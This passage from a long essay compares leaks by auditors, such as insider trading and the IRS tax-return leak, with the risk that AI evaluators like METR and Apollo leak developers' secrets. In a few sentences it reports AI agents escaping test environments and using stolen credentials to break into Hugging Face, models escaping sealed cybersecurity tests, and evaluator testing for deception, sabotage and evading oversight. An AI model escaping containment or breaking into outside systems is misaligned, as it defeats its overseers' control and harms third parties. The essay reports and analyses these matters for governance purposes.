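The SEC (2021) charged him on 10 November, eight weeks after the announcement and less than four months after his first trade. A judge sentenced him to 24 months and ordered him to forfeit $455,017.

### What trading records reveal

Anyone who trades stocks or options on a secret has to place an order, and the broker records the account, the time and the price. Once the news is out, regulators can look for people who bought just before it. Dikshit's options were an extreme example, since few people have an innocent reason to bet heavily that a takeover will happen within days.

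Shaw traded ahead of news at five companies, all of which KPMG had audited, and that is harder to attribute to luck than one well-timed trade. A regulator who notices such a pattern can check phone records to see whom the trader was talking to. Trading through a friend makes the link harder to find, but it also creates a witness, and Shaw had strong reason to cooperate once the FBI found him.

Outsiders detected London and Flanagan, and their firms found out afterwards. Firms are badly placed to find this kind of misuse because they see only the accounts their staff declare, while regulators can see trading across the market.

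### A contractor and the president's tax returns

Littlejohn worked for Booz Allen Hamilton, a consulting firm with contracts at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority. Prosecutors said he had applied for the job to get Donald Trump's tax returns, according to Michigan Public (2024). An employer that checks applicants for debts or a criminal record would be unlikely to discover such a plan.

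The job gave him access to an IRS database. He used broad search terms to hide his interest in one person. The IRS had measures to detect large downloads and uploads from its devices. He got around them by uploading the returns to a private website, and then saved copies on his own devices, including an iPod. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former IRS Contractor Sentenced for Disclosing Tax Return Information to News Organizations* describes these steps.

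Between August and October 2019 he gave Trump's returns to the New York Times. In the summer of 2020 he took the records of thousands of the wealthiest Americans, and that November he gave them to ProPublica, a non-profit news organisation. ProPublica published nearly 50 articles based on them. He then destroyed evidence of what he had done.

The New York Times began publishing stories based on the returns in September 2020, about a year after Littlejohn first gave them to the paper. The stories made it obvious that someone had leaked the returns, but prosecutors did not charge him until 29 September 2023. The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration investigated the case. The Justice Department's announcement leaves out how and when investigators identified Littlejohn, so he may have been a suspect long before he was charged.

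Littlejohn received five years in prison, the maximum for the single count he faced and more than twice Dikshit's sentence. He appealed, and in July 2025 prosecutors were still defending his sentence, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Trump Tax Return Leaker's Five-Year Sentence Fair, DOJ Argues* (2025).

### Money and conviction

Neither Littlejohn's lawyers nor prosecutors thought he leaked for money. His lawyers said he had a "deep, moral belief" that the public had a right to know how much tax rich people paid (Axios, *Ex-IRS contractor who leaked Trump tax records sentenced to 5 years*, 2024). Prosecutors called the same motive a "personal, political agenda" (Anchorage Daily News, *Ex-IRS contractor who leaked Trump's tax returns sentenced to 5 years*, 2024).

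Someone who leaks from conviction may expect to get caught and accept the punishment, but Littlejohn fits this only in part. He pleaded guilty and told the court that he had undermined trust in government, but he also hid his searches, destroyed evidence and appealed his sentence. He seems to have been willing to risk prison while trying hard to avoid it.

A clearer difference is that a trader needs the information to stay secret until he has bought his shares, while someone like Littlejohn needs it published. The owner may therefore never notice the trader's leak, but the trade is recorded under the trader's name or that of someone close to him. Publication alerts the owner to the leak but doesn't identify the leaker, and journalists try to protect their sources. Investigators then have to work from records of who opened what, and Littlejohn's broad searches made those records less useful.

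The motives also call for different deterrents. London might have behaved differently if he had expected to get caught, and a court can take away a trader's profit, but it can't undo the publication of a tax return. Prison may still deter some people who leak for a cause. WSVN's *Ex-IRS contractor gets five years in prison* reports that the judge said Littlejohn's sentence must deter others who might "feel an obligation to break the law". But someone who thinks publishing a secret is worth five years in prison will probably do it anyway, so a firm that holds secrets of great public interest would do better to limit how much any one person can copy.

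### Whether the firm should answer for it

On 26 January 2026 the US Treasury cancelled all 31 of its contracts with Booz Allen, worth $4.8 million a year and $21 million in total (U.S. Department of the Treasury, *Treasury Cancels Contracts with Booz Allen Hamilton*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the firm had failed to put adequate safeguards in place. The Treasury said the breach had affected about 406,000 taxpayers. Booz Allen said the decision surprised it because it had fully supported the investigation (FedScoop, 2026).

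The cancellation is weak evidence that Booz Allen's safeguards were poor. It came more than five years after the thefts and two years after the sentence, under the president whose returns Littlejohn had leaked. The Associated Press headlined its report *Trump's latest retribution hits Booz Allen* (Hussein, 2026). Bessent did not specify in his announcement which safeguards were missing, and the database and monitoring that Littlejohn got around belonged to the IRS. Booz Allen chose and employed him and may have supervised him badly, but the Treasury offered no evidence that it had.

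The SEC neither charged nor blamed Deloitte, and described the firm's compliance procedures at length, according to Financial Advisor's *Distancing Firms From Employees' Misdeeds*. Deloitte presented itself as a victim and sued Flanagan, who invoked his right against self-incrimination 800 times in his deposition. A Delaware court found him liable for breach of contract, breach of fiduciary duty and fraud, according to Delaware Litigation's *Deloitte Wins Summary Judgment Against Former Partner* (2009).

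There is a good argument for leniency toward the firm. No employer can stop every determined liar, and a firm that expects to lose its contracts over one employee has a reason to keep quiet about him. But the firm was paid for the work and chose which employees would see the client's secrets, usually with little input from the client. If it faces no consequences when one of them leaks, it has less reason to vet them.

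It would be reasonable to separate compensation from punishment. A firm could pay for the harm to its clients regardless of fault, including the legal fees Walgreens and USG incurred because of a Deloitte partner. It could lose contracts or pay fines only if its controls were inadequate. By that standard, Deloitte deserved some criticism for relying on its partners to report their own investments accurately, but too little evidence has been published to judge Booz Allen.

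### Who gets caught

Prosecuted cases overrepresent leaks that leave traces. Three of these men were involved in trades that a broker recorded, and the fourth gave his documents to newspapers. A consultant who tells a competitor about a client's prices over dinner leaves neither a trading record nor a published document. London once gave Shaw confidential information in front of other people on a golf outing. If one of those people had used it to negotiate a better deal with the client, regulators would have had no suspicious trade to find.

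The times to detection below run from the first known tip, insider trade or disclosure. They are likely to be shorter than those for leaks in general, because they leave out leaks that nobody has detected yet.

| Person | Access | Route out | Time to detection | Detector | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| London | Led clients' audits | Phone calls with a friend | About 20 months | Market regulators; his broker had also frozen the friend's account | 14 months in prison, $100,000 fine |
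| Flanagan | Advised on audits and saw draft results | Own trades and calls to his son | Almost 3 years | Federal regulators | 21 months in prison, $100,000 penalty, $1.05 million SEC settlement |
| Dikshit | Advised the buyer in a takeover | Own trades; no known leak | Under 4 months, to the charge | SEC and federal prosecutors | 24 months in prison, $455,017 forfeited |
| Littlejohn | Searched an IRS database | Private website, then journalists | About 1 year to publication, 4 years to the charge | News articles exposed the leak; the Treasury's tax inspector general investigated | 5 years in prison, $5,000 fine |

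## How often leaks happen

Prosecutors and newspapers find leaks one at a time, so their cases are little help in estimating how likely any particular auditor is to leak. ASIC, Australia's corporate regulator, published the closest thing to a wider count, a review of complaints inside the Big Four, on 25 November 2026. Academics have also looked for signs of leaks in companies' choice of auditors and in the prices companies pay to buy each other.

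### ASIC's count of complaints

ASIC began its review of Australia's Big Four audit firms in July 2026, after the allegations about KPMG and Lendlease's board papers became public. According to Umesh's *ASIC finds 35 audit complaints at Australia's Big Four* (2026), recent events had suggested that the firms' internal records might reveal problems that routine surveillance missed. ASIC wanted to know whether the firms had received complaints about misconduct by auditors, such as misusing or disclosing confidential information (Accounting Times, *ASIC commences major probe into audit complaints across big 4 firms*, 2026), and it used its legal powers to make them hand over the records. Together, the four firms audit more than 94 per cent of Australia's listed companies by market value.

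The Straits Times reports that the firms recorded 3,215 internal complaints of all kinds in the three years from July 2023. ASIC examined the 558 from the audit side, and 35 of those raised questions about how someone had conducted an audit or about misuse of an audit client's information. Those 35 were 1.1 per cent of all the complaints and 6.3 per cent of the audit ones.

Neither percentage is a leak rate, partly because the 35 complaints also cover other kinds of misconduct. The most common concern was audit work that staff had falsified, documented inaccurately or recorded without enough evidence. Some complaints were about staff marking tests as complete without doing them, or possibly manipulating the samples they tested. Faking a test deceives investors, but it doesn't disclose a client's information. ASIC did find complaints about sharing and misusing client information, including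 during a tender for an audit, but these may be a small minority. If there were ten, they would make up 0.3 per cent of all complaints.

The other 523 audit complaints may also include some leaks. Those complaints covered bullying, sexual harassment and sending sensitive information to personal email accounts, according to Head Topics' *ASIC Finds 35 Serious Misconduct Allegations at Big Four Audit Firms*, a partly machine-written digest of press reports. Emailing a client's papers to a personal account puts them outside the firm's control, but it isn't necessarily a leak, since the sender may have been allowed to read them.

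A bigger problem is dividing by the number of complaints. A leak rate should be calculated using the number of people who could have leaked, or the number of clients whose secrets they held. If a firm set up a friendlier hotline and complaints about bullying doubled, the share of complaints about leaks would fall even if staff leaked as much as before.

Dividing the complaints by the number of auditors instead would not give a reliable leak rate. The four firms employ more than 500 registered company auditors, so 35 complaints over three years would be at most 2.3 per 100 auditors a year. As a leak rate, that could be far too high, because most of the complaints may have nothing to do with leaks, and junior staff who aren't registered also see clients' files. It could also be far too low, because one complaint can be about several people, and leaks that nobody complained about aren't counted.

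The complaints are also allegations, and ASIC did not investigate every one in detail or reach a finding about every person named. The firms had substantiated some, and had fired or replaced staff, redone audits and issued warnings. Others may be mistaken or malicious. But Head Topics reports that firms sometimes rejected credible complaints because no documents supported them, so a rejected complaint was not necessarily false.

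### Leaks that nobody complains about

A leak appears in ASIC's count only if a colleague notices it, realises that it is wrong and is willing to report it, and any of these steps can fail. The KPMG partner Kim Lawry, for example, said she hadn't known that Lendlease's scorecard was confidential. Someone who does recognise a leak may still keep quiet, because the person responsible is often more senior. Some people who complained to the Big Four said they had faced retaliation. The client usually can't complain either, because it doesn't know about the leak.

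The way firms handled complaints could also hide leaks. Human resources teams usually led the reviews, and some looked into bullying or workload but ignored the problem with the audit. For example, if a junior auditor complains that her manager shouted at her for refusing to open another client's file, the firm might record this as bullying and never investigate the manager's request. ASIC also found that the firms did not seem to have checked whether a problem in one audit had occurred in others, so a single complaint might be the only sign of a problem that happened many times.

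ASIC could count only what it received, and most of the firms withheld or redacted documents, claimed legal privilege extensively and missed deadlines. The total was still changing late in the review. Accounting Times' *Top 5 takeaways from ASIC hearing into KPMG* reports that ASIC's chair, Sarah Court, told a parliamentary committee there were 551 complaints, but the final number was 558. The seven extra complaints make little difference to the shares, but the withheld and redacted material might. No regulations directly govern how audit firms handle internal complaints, so the four firms may not have recorded the same things. ASIC is separately investigating whether KPMG misstated its public transparency reports by omitting internal whistleblower complaints.

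An earlier ASIC review suggests that auditors may not report their own breaches. In 2025, ASIC checked whether 15 auditors were following the independence rules, which limit how long someone can audit the same company and what other ties they may have to it. Nine had not met the rotation requirements, and five had relationships with clients that could threaten their independence. None of the 15 had reported the potential breaches to ASIC, even though it had sent them a reminder (Vergara, 2025, *ASIC raises alarm on auditor independence, conflicts of interest*). These breaches weren't leaks, and some of the auditors may have thought they were complying. But how long someone has audited a company is easy to look up, while a leak may leave no record, so auditors probably don't report their own leaks more often.

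The 35 complaints are weak evidence that leaks are widespread, though two Australian senators drew strong conclusions about misconduct from them. Deborah O'Neill said they showed more than "just a few bad apples", and Barbara Pocock saw a culture of misconduct "right across the Big Four". The senators may be right, but ASIC did not say whether the complaints involved all four firms. Some of the issues were also part of matters ASIC was already investigating, including the one at KPMG. The whistleblower there complained during the three years the review covered, so at least some of what ASIC found about client information in tenders may come from the case that prompted the review.

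### Companies that avoid their rivals' auditors

A company that worries about its auditor talking to a competitor can hire one that the competitor doesn't use. Daniel Aobdia's *Proprietary information spillovers and supplier choice* (2015) found that American listed companies with more to lose from a rival learning their secrets were less likely to share an auditor with that rival.

Companies have a good reason to hire an auditor who works for their competitors, since that auditor already knows the industry. Some apparently give up this expertise to better protect their secrets from those competitors.

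But the study measures companies' fear of leaks, which is only indirect evidence that auditors leak. Finance directors may have heard stories from colleagues at other companies, or they may just be cautious because they can't check what their auditor's staff talk about. An auditor might also turn down a client's rival to avoid an awkward conversation, even if it is confident that its staff would keep the two companies' information separate.

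Kang, Lennox and Pandey (2022) found in *Client concerns about information spillovers from sharing audit partners* that concern about leaks also makes rivals less likely to share the individual partner who leads each audit. This suggests that clients worry at least partly about what one partner learns from one client and takes to the next. If they thought that information flowed freely through the whole firm, having a different partner there would do little to reassure them. But a firm might also give rivals different partners just to spread the work, since rivals often close their accounts on the same date and need their partner most in the same few weeks.

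Some large companies have to share an auditor with a rival because there are so few big audit firms. But if the companies with the most valuable secrets try hardest to avoid sharing, those that do share probably have less to lose. A study of only the companies that share an auditor could therefore underestimate how much sharing would harm the rest.

### Takeovers with the same auditor on both sides

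Takeovers offer a more direct test, because the buyer would benefit a great deal from knowing what the target company's auditor knows. A buyer normally has to offer a premium over the current share price, but it could offer less if it learned that the target's managers were privately worried about next year's sales.

*Shared auditors in mergers and acquisitions* (Dhaliwal, Lamoreaux and colleagues, 2016) found that the buyer and the target had the same auditor in nearly a quarter of takeovers between listed American companies. In those deals, buyers paid lower premiums than in deals where the companies had different auditors. When the companies announced the deal, the target's shares also gained less and the buyer's did better. This is what one would expect if information were reaching the buyer through the auditor.

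In *Common auditors in M&A transactions*, Cai, Kim and colleagues (2016) gave a more favourable account of the same kind of deal. They found that deals were better when the two companies shared an auditor, judging by how the companies' shares reacted to the announcement. The benefit was larger when the same local office had audited both companies. They argue that a shared auditor reduces uncertainty, which helps managers avoid bad acquisitions.

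Both results could be true. A better-informed buyer makes fewer mistakes, which raises the total value of the deal, and can bargain harder, which shifts some of that value away from the target's shareholders. It is still unclear how the buyer became better informed.

It could have done so without any leak. Each large audit firm has its own methods for applying accounting rules, so two companies with the same auditor are likely to treat items such as doubtful debts in similar ways. This would make the target's published accounts easier for the buyer's finance staff to understand. Once talks have begun, the target may also authorise its auditor to show the buyer some of its working papers, which may go more smoothly when the buyer already knows the auditor. Companies that share an auditor are also more likely to be in the same industry or city, where executives know each other and hear the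 same gossip. Even after adjusting for industry and city, researchers can't easily rule out the effect of this gossip.

The result about local offices fits both explanations. People in the same office eat lunch together, which makes a leak easier. They also train together and review each other's work, which makes the two sets of accounts more alike.

The lower premiums are harder to explain without a leak. If a shared auditor only made accounts easier to compare, we might expect the target to gain too, since a buyer that is less worried about hidden problems can afford to pay more. But even without a leak, other potential buyers may stay away if they think one bidder understands the target better than they do, and less competition lowers the price.

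A better test would use companies that came to share an auditor by accident, for example because their two audit firms merged. If premiums fell even before the merged firm had aligned its methods, leaks would become the more likely explanation. Even that test wouldn't show how many leaks happened, because a lower average premium could come from serious leaks in a few deals or from a small, legal advantage in all of them.

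### What a small risk per person adds up to

Without a measured rate, a client can still work out what different rates would mean. Let p be the chance that one cleared person leaks the client's secrets in a given year. The chance that she doesn't is 1 − p. Assume that people leak independently, so that one person's leak makes another's neither more nor less likely. The chance that none of N people leaks over T years is then 1 − p multiplied by itself once for each person in each year, or (1 − p)^(NT). The chance of at least one leak is whatever remains:

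1 − (1 − p)^(NT)

An auditor with 50 cleared people who each keep their access for three years has 150 person-years of exposure. If p is 0.1 per cent, so that one person in a thousand leaks each year, the chance of at least one leak is 14 per cent. If p is 1 per cent, it is 78 per cent. Both rates are assumptions. We can't tell from ASIC's count or the takeover studies which is closer to the real rate, and the real rate could lie outside this range.

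Even a very trustworthy group becomes risky if it is large enough. If each person has a 1 per cent chance of leaking each year, a client whose secret is known to 50 people will probably suffer a leak within three years. To keep the chance of a leak below 5 per cent over that period, each person's yearly chance of leaking would have to be about 0.03 per cent, or one in 2,900. With only ten cleared people, the chance of a leak over three years is 3 per cent at the lower assumed rate and 26 per cent at the higher one.

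An auditor can't easily prove that its staff are as reliable as the lower rate implies, even if none of them has ever leaked. If p were 0.1 per cent, a firm would have a 5 per cent chance of going about 3,000 person-years without a leak, so a client would need to see a clean record at least that long to rule out a higher rate with the usual 95 per cent confidence. An auditor with 50 cleared people would need 60 years to build that record. This also assumes that somebody notices every leak. If people notice only one in five, a firm whose true rate is 0.5 per cent will look like one whose rate is 0.1 per cent.

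### One auditor or five

The same arithmetic can help AI developers decide whether and how to share an auditor. Suppose five developers need an auditor for three years, and p is 0.1 per cent. They could all hire one auditor whose 50 staff can see all five developers' information, each hire a different auditor with 50 staff, or share one auditor that assigns ten of its 50 staff to each developer and keeps the teams apart. Assume that anyone who leaks gives away everything they can see.

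| Arrangement | People who can see each developer's secrets | Expected leaks | Expected developers exposed | Chance that a given developer is exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One auditor, 50 staff who see everything | 50 | 0.15 | 0.75 | 14% |
| Five auditors, 50 staff each | 50 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 14% |
| One auditor, 10 staff per developer | 10 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 3% |

The expected number of leaks is the number of people times the number of years times p. The next column multiplies that by the number of developers each leak exposes, which is five when everyone sees everything and one otherwise. That column counts a developer twice if two leaks expose it.

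If five developers each hire a separate auditor, there will be five times as many leaks as if they shared one whose staff see everything, because five times as many people hold secrets. But each leak exposes one developer instead of five, so the total harm is the same on average. A developer that cares only about its own secrets has no reason to prefer either arrangement, since 50 people know its secrets either way.

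If all five developers share one auditor, there is a 14 per cent chance that they all lose their secrets at once. With five auditors, the chance that all five developers suffer a leak is about one in 19,000, though a leak affecting only one or two of them is much more likely. A government worried about someone obtaining the whole industry's secrets should therefore prefer five auditors, even though it should also expect more leaks.

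The arrangement with ten people per developer does better because fewer people know each secret. The figures would be the same for five separate auditors with ten staff each, so sharing an auditor makes no difference. But if the ten people auditing one developer can open the files on the other four, the arrangement is no better than one in which all 50 staff see everything.

### People who leak together

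The formula assumes that people leak independently, and in the known cases they often didn't. Brian Sweet drew his friend Cynthia Holder into leaking the PCAOB's secrets, and Peter-John Collins's colleagues at PwC passed on what he told them. People find it easier to leak once someone else has done it and those around them have accepted it.

A firm's culture can also raise or lower p for all its staff at once. Suppose half of all audit firms are careful, with p at 0.1 per cent, half are careless, with p at 1 per cent, and clients can't tell them apart. A developer that picks a firm with 50 cleared staff at random then has a 46 per cent chance of at least one leak in three years. Putting the average rate, 0.55 per cent, into the formula would give 56 per cent. The expected number of leaks is the same in both calculations, but the chance of at least one is lower in the first because most leaks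 happen at the careless firms, some of which leak several times.

If half of auditors are careless, five developers who share one auditor picked at random have a 50 per cent chance of all having a careless one. If each developer instead picks its own at random, that chance falls to about 3 per cent. Using several auditors also lets developers compare them, but this helps only if leaks come to light.

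The formula also leaves out theft by outsiders. A hacker who gets into the auditor's file server may be able to copy everything on it, no matter how few people the auditor has cleared. Reducing a team from 50 people to 10 leaves fewer passwords to steal, but it doesn't fix a flaw in the server.

Smaller teams have drawbacks too. The people who might leak are also the ones doing the audit, and ten people can run fewer tests than 50 and are less likely to include someone who knows the particular way a model might fail. They are also less likely to notice when one of them leaks. In both KPMG cases, people in the firm's own audit business raised the alarm. In a team of ten, only nine colleagues might notice a leak, and they may all be friends who are reluctant to report each other.

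## What AI auditors hold now and are about to hold

AI testing already comes close to having several developers share one auditor. In early 2026, METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, assessed the risk that AI agents that developers use internally might act against those developers' wishes. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chains of thought. A chain of thought is the text a model writes while it works out an answer, and developers often hide it from customers. METR could see how capable four rivals' unreleased models were, information that none of the four companies would willingly have shared with the others.

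METR and similar organisations usually call themselves evaluators. Until recently they mostly tested individual models, which is a narrower job than auditing a company. In the autumn of 2026 some of them began moving into developers' offices.

### What evaluators have seen so far

Apollo Research tests models for deception and sabotage. Its *Scheming research* lists a July 2026 assessment that compared OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with pre-release checkpoints, which are versions saved before the finished one. OpenAI gave outside groups early checkpoints of the earlier GPT-5 to test whether it could, among other things, hack computers, plan laboratory work or evade oversight. Commercial firms such as Irregular also test models' hacking abilities.

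The British government's AI Security Institute also tests models regularly. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that the institute and Apollo had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Testers who question a model for a few days can learn how capable it is, but much less about how the developer made it.

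Evaluators who read documents learn more. When METR reviewed an Anthropic report on the risks of automating AI research, Anthropic gave it five passages that the public version left out. METR also received a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*.

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a hub where AI developers share models and tools. OpenAI brought in two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit to investigate. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the three spent six days at OpenAI's offices and had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. Because the software that did the analysis also received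 the records, somebody has to secure it too.

### Four levels of assurance

The more certain an auditor has to be, the more confidential information she needs. Brundage and colleagues describe four AI Assurance Levels, from AAL-1 to AAL-4. At AAL-1, which they consider the best of current practice, the auditor relies heavily on what the company tells her and can draw conclusions mainly about one particular system. At AAL-2 she sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's word and looks at risks across the whole company. At AAL-3 she leaves fewer assumptions unchecked, and at AAL-4 she can rule out that the company has deceived her about anything important.

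They recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI generally and AAL-2 in the near term for the most advanced developers. They think the top two levels are not yet feasible. Depending on the level and scope of the audit, they want auditors to have varying amounts of information, including model internals, training processes, how the company allocates computing power, governance records and interviews with staff.

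Suppose a developer claims that it monitors every internal use of its newest model. An auditor at AAL-1 might read a description of the monitor and try to evade it. At AAL-2 she might also search the logs and question the engineers who run the monitor. To be certain at AAL-4 that nobody had left an unmonitored copy running, she would need to account for all of the developer's computers. A rival could learn from the records she used what the developer was training and how much it was spending.

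Charnock and colleagues have a separate scale for the evaluator's access. With black-box access, she can only send the model questions and read its output. With grey-box access, she can also see some of its internal workings, and with white-box access she can see all of them and retrain the model. The scale also covers how much the developer explains and how long the evaluator has. Deep access doesn't guarantee much assurance, because a developer could give her full access to one model and never mention another.

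### Who would want the secrets

METR (2026) sorts the information it holds by sensitivity. The most sensitive kind includes model architectures, training processes, release dates and incidents inside developers. The next most sensitive kind includes the outputs of private models, hidden chains of thought, and access keys for unreleased models or for models without their usual safeguards.

Rivals would want the training methods most. Even learning about a failed experiment can help a rival avoid the same mistake and save computing time. Evaluators can sometimes work out such secrets without being told. Charnock and colleagues note that the probabilities a model assigns to its next words, which developers may share for testing, can reveal its size and parts of its architecture. A rival with enough raw chains of thought could also train its own model to imitate them.

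Criminals would be more interested in security weaknesses. Many developers use classifiers, which are separate programs that block dangerous requests and answers. An evaluator who tests a classifier learns which requests get past it, and her notes would help anyone else trying to get past it. Evaluators may also use a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests, and anyone who stole the key to that version could use it too.

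Information about release dates and unreleased capabilities is worth money to investors and gamblers. In February, METR (2026) described its confidentiality rules, which warn staff about forecasting on public prediction markets when they may have inside knowledge. If the market identifies its customers, a bet there might leave a record, as the McKinsey partner Puneet Dikshit's options trades did.

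Information about incidents interests journalists and lawyers. California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over what the state's attorney general called a loss of control. He counted the Hugging Face break-in as one of 80 incidents, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. An outside investigator's notes on such an incident could be valuable evidence for either side.

Employees can reveal secrets by implication. METR points out in its rules that if an employee confirms that METR has no access to a model, people can guess what her silence means on other occasions. Its staff refer to unreleased models by codenames such as "playful-panda", even when both speakers know which model they mean. Only the researchers evaluating a model can see what it writes. New employees practise answering awkward questions in mock interviews.

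This is an ethical wall, and METR's seems better than the one KPMG put up around Prince Jefri's affairs in 1998, because it is part of how the organisation normally works. But separating teams doesn't stop a researcher from remembering what she saw at another developer last month.

### Into the developers' offices

Evaluators have a good argument for more access. Until recently they often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Some of the worst risks may come from models that the developer uses internally but has not released.

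In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed outside evaluators in his company. Sam Altman of OpenAI soon promised the same, with "employee-like access". Later that month Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord on AI. The accord is voluntary and encourages companies to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026).

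State law may go further. Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual independent audits from 2028, and California legislators have considered two bills on outside checks of AI, SB 813 and AB 1405. If audits happen every year, the number of people who have seen each developer's secrets will keep growing.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that the company had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which summarises a TechCrunch report, describes three tiers of evaluator at Anthropic. Only METR is in the top tier. Evaluators in the middle tier get less information but can publish without permission. Those in the bottom tier, including the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish.

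OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November, naming Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Their terms differ a good deal. Apollo published its terms in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026), and Transluce did so in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger Mowshowitz (2026), quotes OpenAI's description of what METR and Goodfire will do.

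| Evaluator and developer | People and time | What they can see | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six researchers | Internal tools roughly like those of Anthropic's own risk teams; staff may talk to them as colleagues | Anthropic can ask for narrow redactions, such as customer data and model architecture, but can't block publication |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Six people, four months | Selected unreleased models and checkpoints, training data, records of flagged behaviour | OpenAI approves which employees they talk to and can ask for redactions |
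| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December | A few models, at least one of them internal-only, with raw chains of thought; selected internal tests | OpenAI approves Transluce's staff; no published results on internal-only models |
| METR at OpenAI | Not announced | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Access "agreed" with OpenAI |
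| Goodfire at OpenAI | Not announced | The insides of models during training | Mainly reports to OpenAI's own researchers |

METR is therefore due to work for two direct competitors at once, with deep access to at least one of them.

Critics say OpenAI has offered much less access than Altman promised, and Transluce itself says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, complained that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). She also said assessors can talk freely only to employees on an approved list. OpenAI replied that this kind of work has no standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors.

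The critics are right that an assessor who can't read what employees tell each other will miss problems. But Slack would also contain much of what a rival wants to know, including plans unrelated to safety, so keeping assessors out of it reduces what they could leak.

Other limits do little to keep secrets from leaking. Apollo cannot publish what it learns in conversation with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. That rule may prevent mistakes and spare OpenAI embarrassment, but it doesn't stop an assessor who has heard a secret from repeating it to a friend.

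### Leaks, break-ins and near misses

None of the incidents that METR, OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed is a confirmed leak of a developer's secrets by an evaluator, though METR came close twice in 2026.

In March a METR researcher was running AI agents on a personal cloud server, through an app that an AI had largely written. A flaw in the app silently switched off the login, leaving the server open to the internet for several days. An attacker found the server and asked one of the agents for the key it used to reach a developer's public models. Over three weeks, the attacker used the key to spend about $600,000 worth of credits. METR didn't notice, partly because its normal work uses a lot of computing and produces many odd error messages. The developer had also given METR the credits for free, so no bill arrived. The researcher had no access to sensitive data, and METR believes the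 attacker got nothing except the key.

The second incident could have been much worse. In May METR received a tip that hackers were targeting it, possibly to get access to frontier models. The hackers tried stolen passwords, sent phishing messages and used AI agents to look for flaws. Around the same time, METR accidentally left an internal database open to queries through its public website. The database was supposed to hold nothing sensitive, but some outputs from sensitive models had ended up in it. The hackers probed that part of the site but, as far as METR can tell, did not find the flaw. METR took that part offline, restored it a few days later without noticing the flaw, and learned of the flaw only when an independent security researcher reported it.

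METR deserves credit for publishing this, and an outside security firm checked its findings on the first incident. But METR wrote the account itself and showed the text to several of the AI companies it works with, whose comments led to minor wording changes. Its staff also keep a log of slips and near misses, though METR has not published how many entries the log has or how serious they are.

In a dispute at OpenAI, confidential information allegedly went the other way, from a developer to an evaluator. Around the start of October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The Wall Street Journal reported that they had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation (quoted in Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*). OpenAI said they had broken "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and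 that it had found a further breach of trust (Financial Express, *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*).

Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's Hugging Face investigation. He says OpenAI told him it was firing him over how he communicated with METR, but didn't specify what he had done. He also says that talking to METR was his job. Balesni denies leaking intellectual property, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). The researchers say they were actually fired for their safety advocacy, which OpenAI denies (Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026)). OpenAI has not published its evidence, so outsiders can't tell who is right. Even if OpenAI's account is true, this would be a leak by a developer's own staff.

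The case does show how unclear the line between normal work and a leak can be. Anthropic encourages its staff to tell METR what they would tell a colleague working on alignment. Apollo's assessors must bring OpenAI in before having a substantive conversation with an OpenAI employee who isn't on Apollo's approved list. A remark that is a normal part of the job at Anthropic could therefore be a leak at OpenAI.

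Two other kinds of incident provide little evidence about whether evaluators keep secrets. In the first, attackers broke into Hugging Face, which supplies the AI industry. No evaluator caused the break-in, but it matters for the future because Anthropic is in early talks for Hugging Face to become one of its evaluators. In the second, Anthropic's Claude models escaped from cybersecurity tests that were supposed to be sealed off and got into the real systems of outside organisations (Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*). Failing to contain a model is dangerous, but nobody passed on a developer's secrets.

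Even a record with no leaks would prove very little so far. Apollo's six people will spend four months at OpenAI, or two person-years in total. If each had a 1 per cent chance of leaking in a year, which would be alarmingly high, there would still be a 98 per cent chance that none of them leaked during the pilot.

Leaks also take time to come out. A leak from METR's exercise with the four developers in early 2026 would come out in the summer of 2033 if it took as long to emerge as Peter-John Collins's email about the start date of Australia's tax law.

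### Who pays the evaluators

PwC partners leaked tax plans because they had advice to sell. A nonprofit that only tests models has less to gain from a developer's secrets, so most AI evaluators look safer than the Big Four in this respect. But evaluators also depend on a handful of developers for access. KPMG Australia lost Lendlease and kept most of its clients, whereas an evaluator would have little work left if three or four developers stopped trusting it. That gives evaluators a strong reason to be careful, but also a reason not to disclose a leak that nobody else has noticed.

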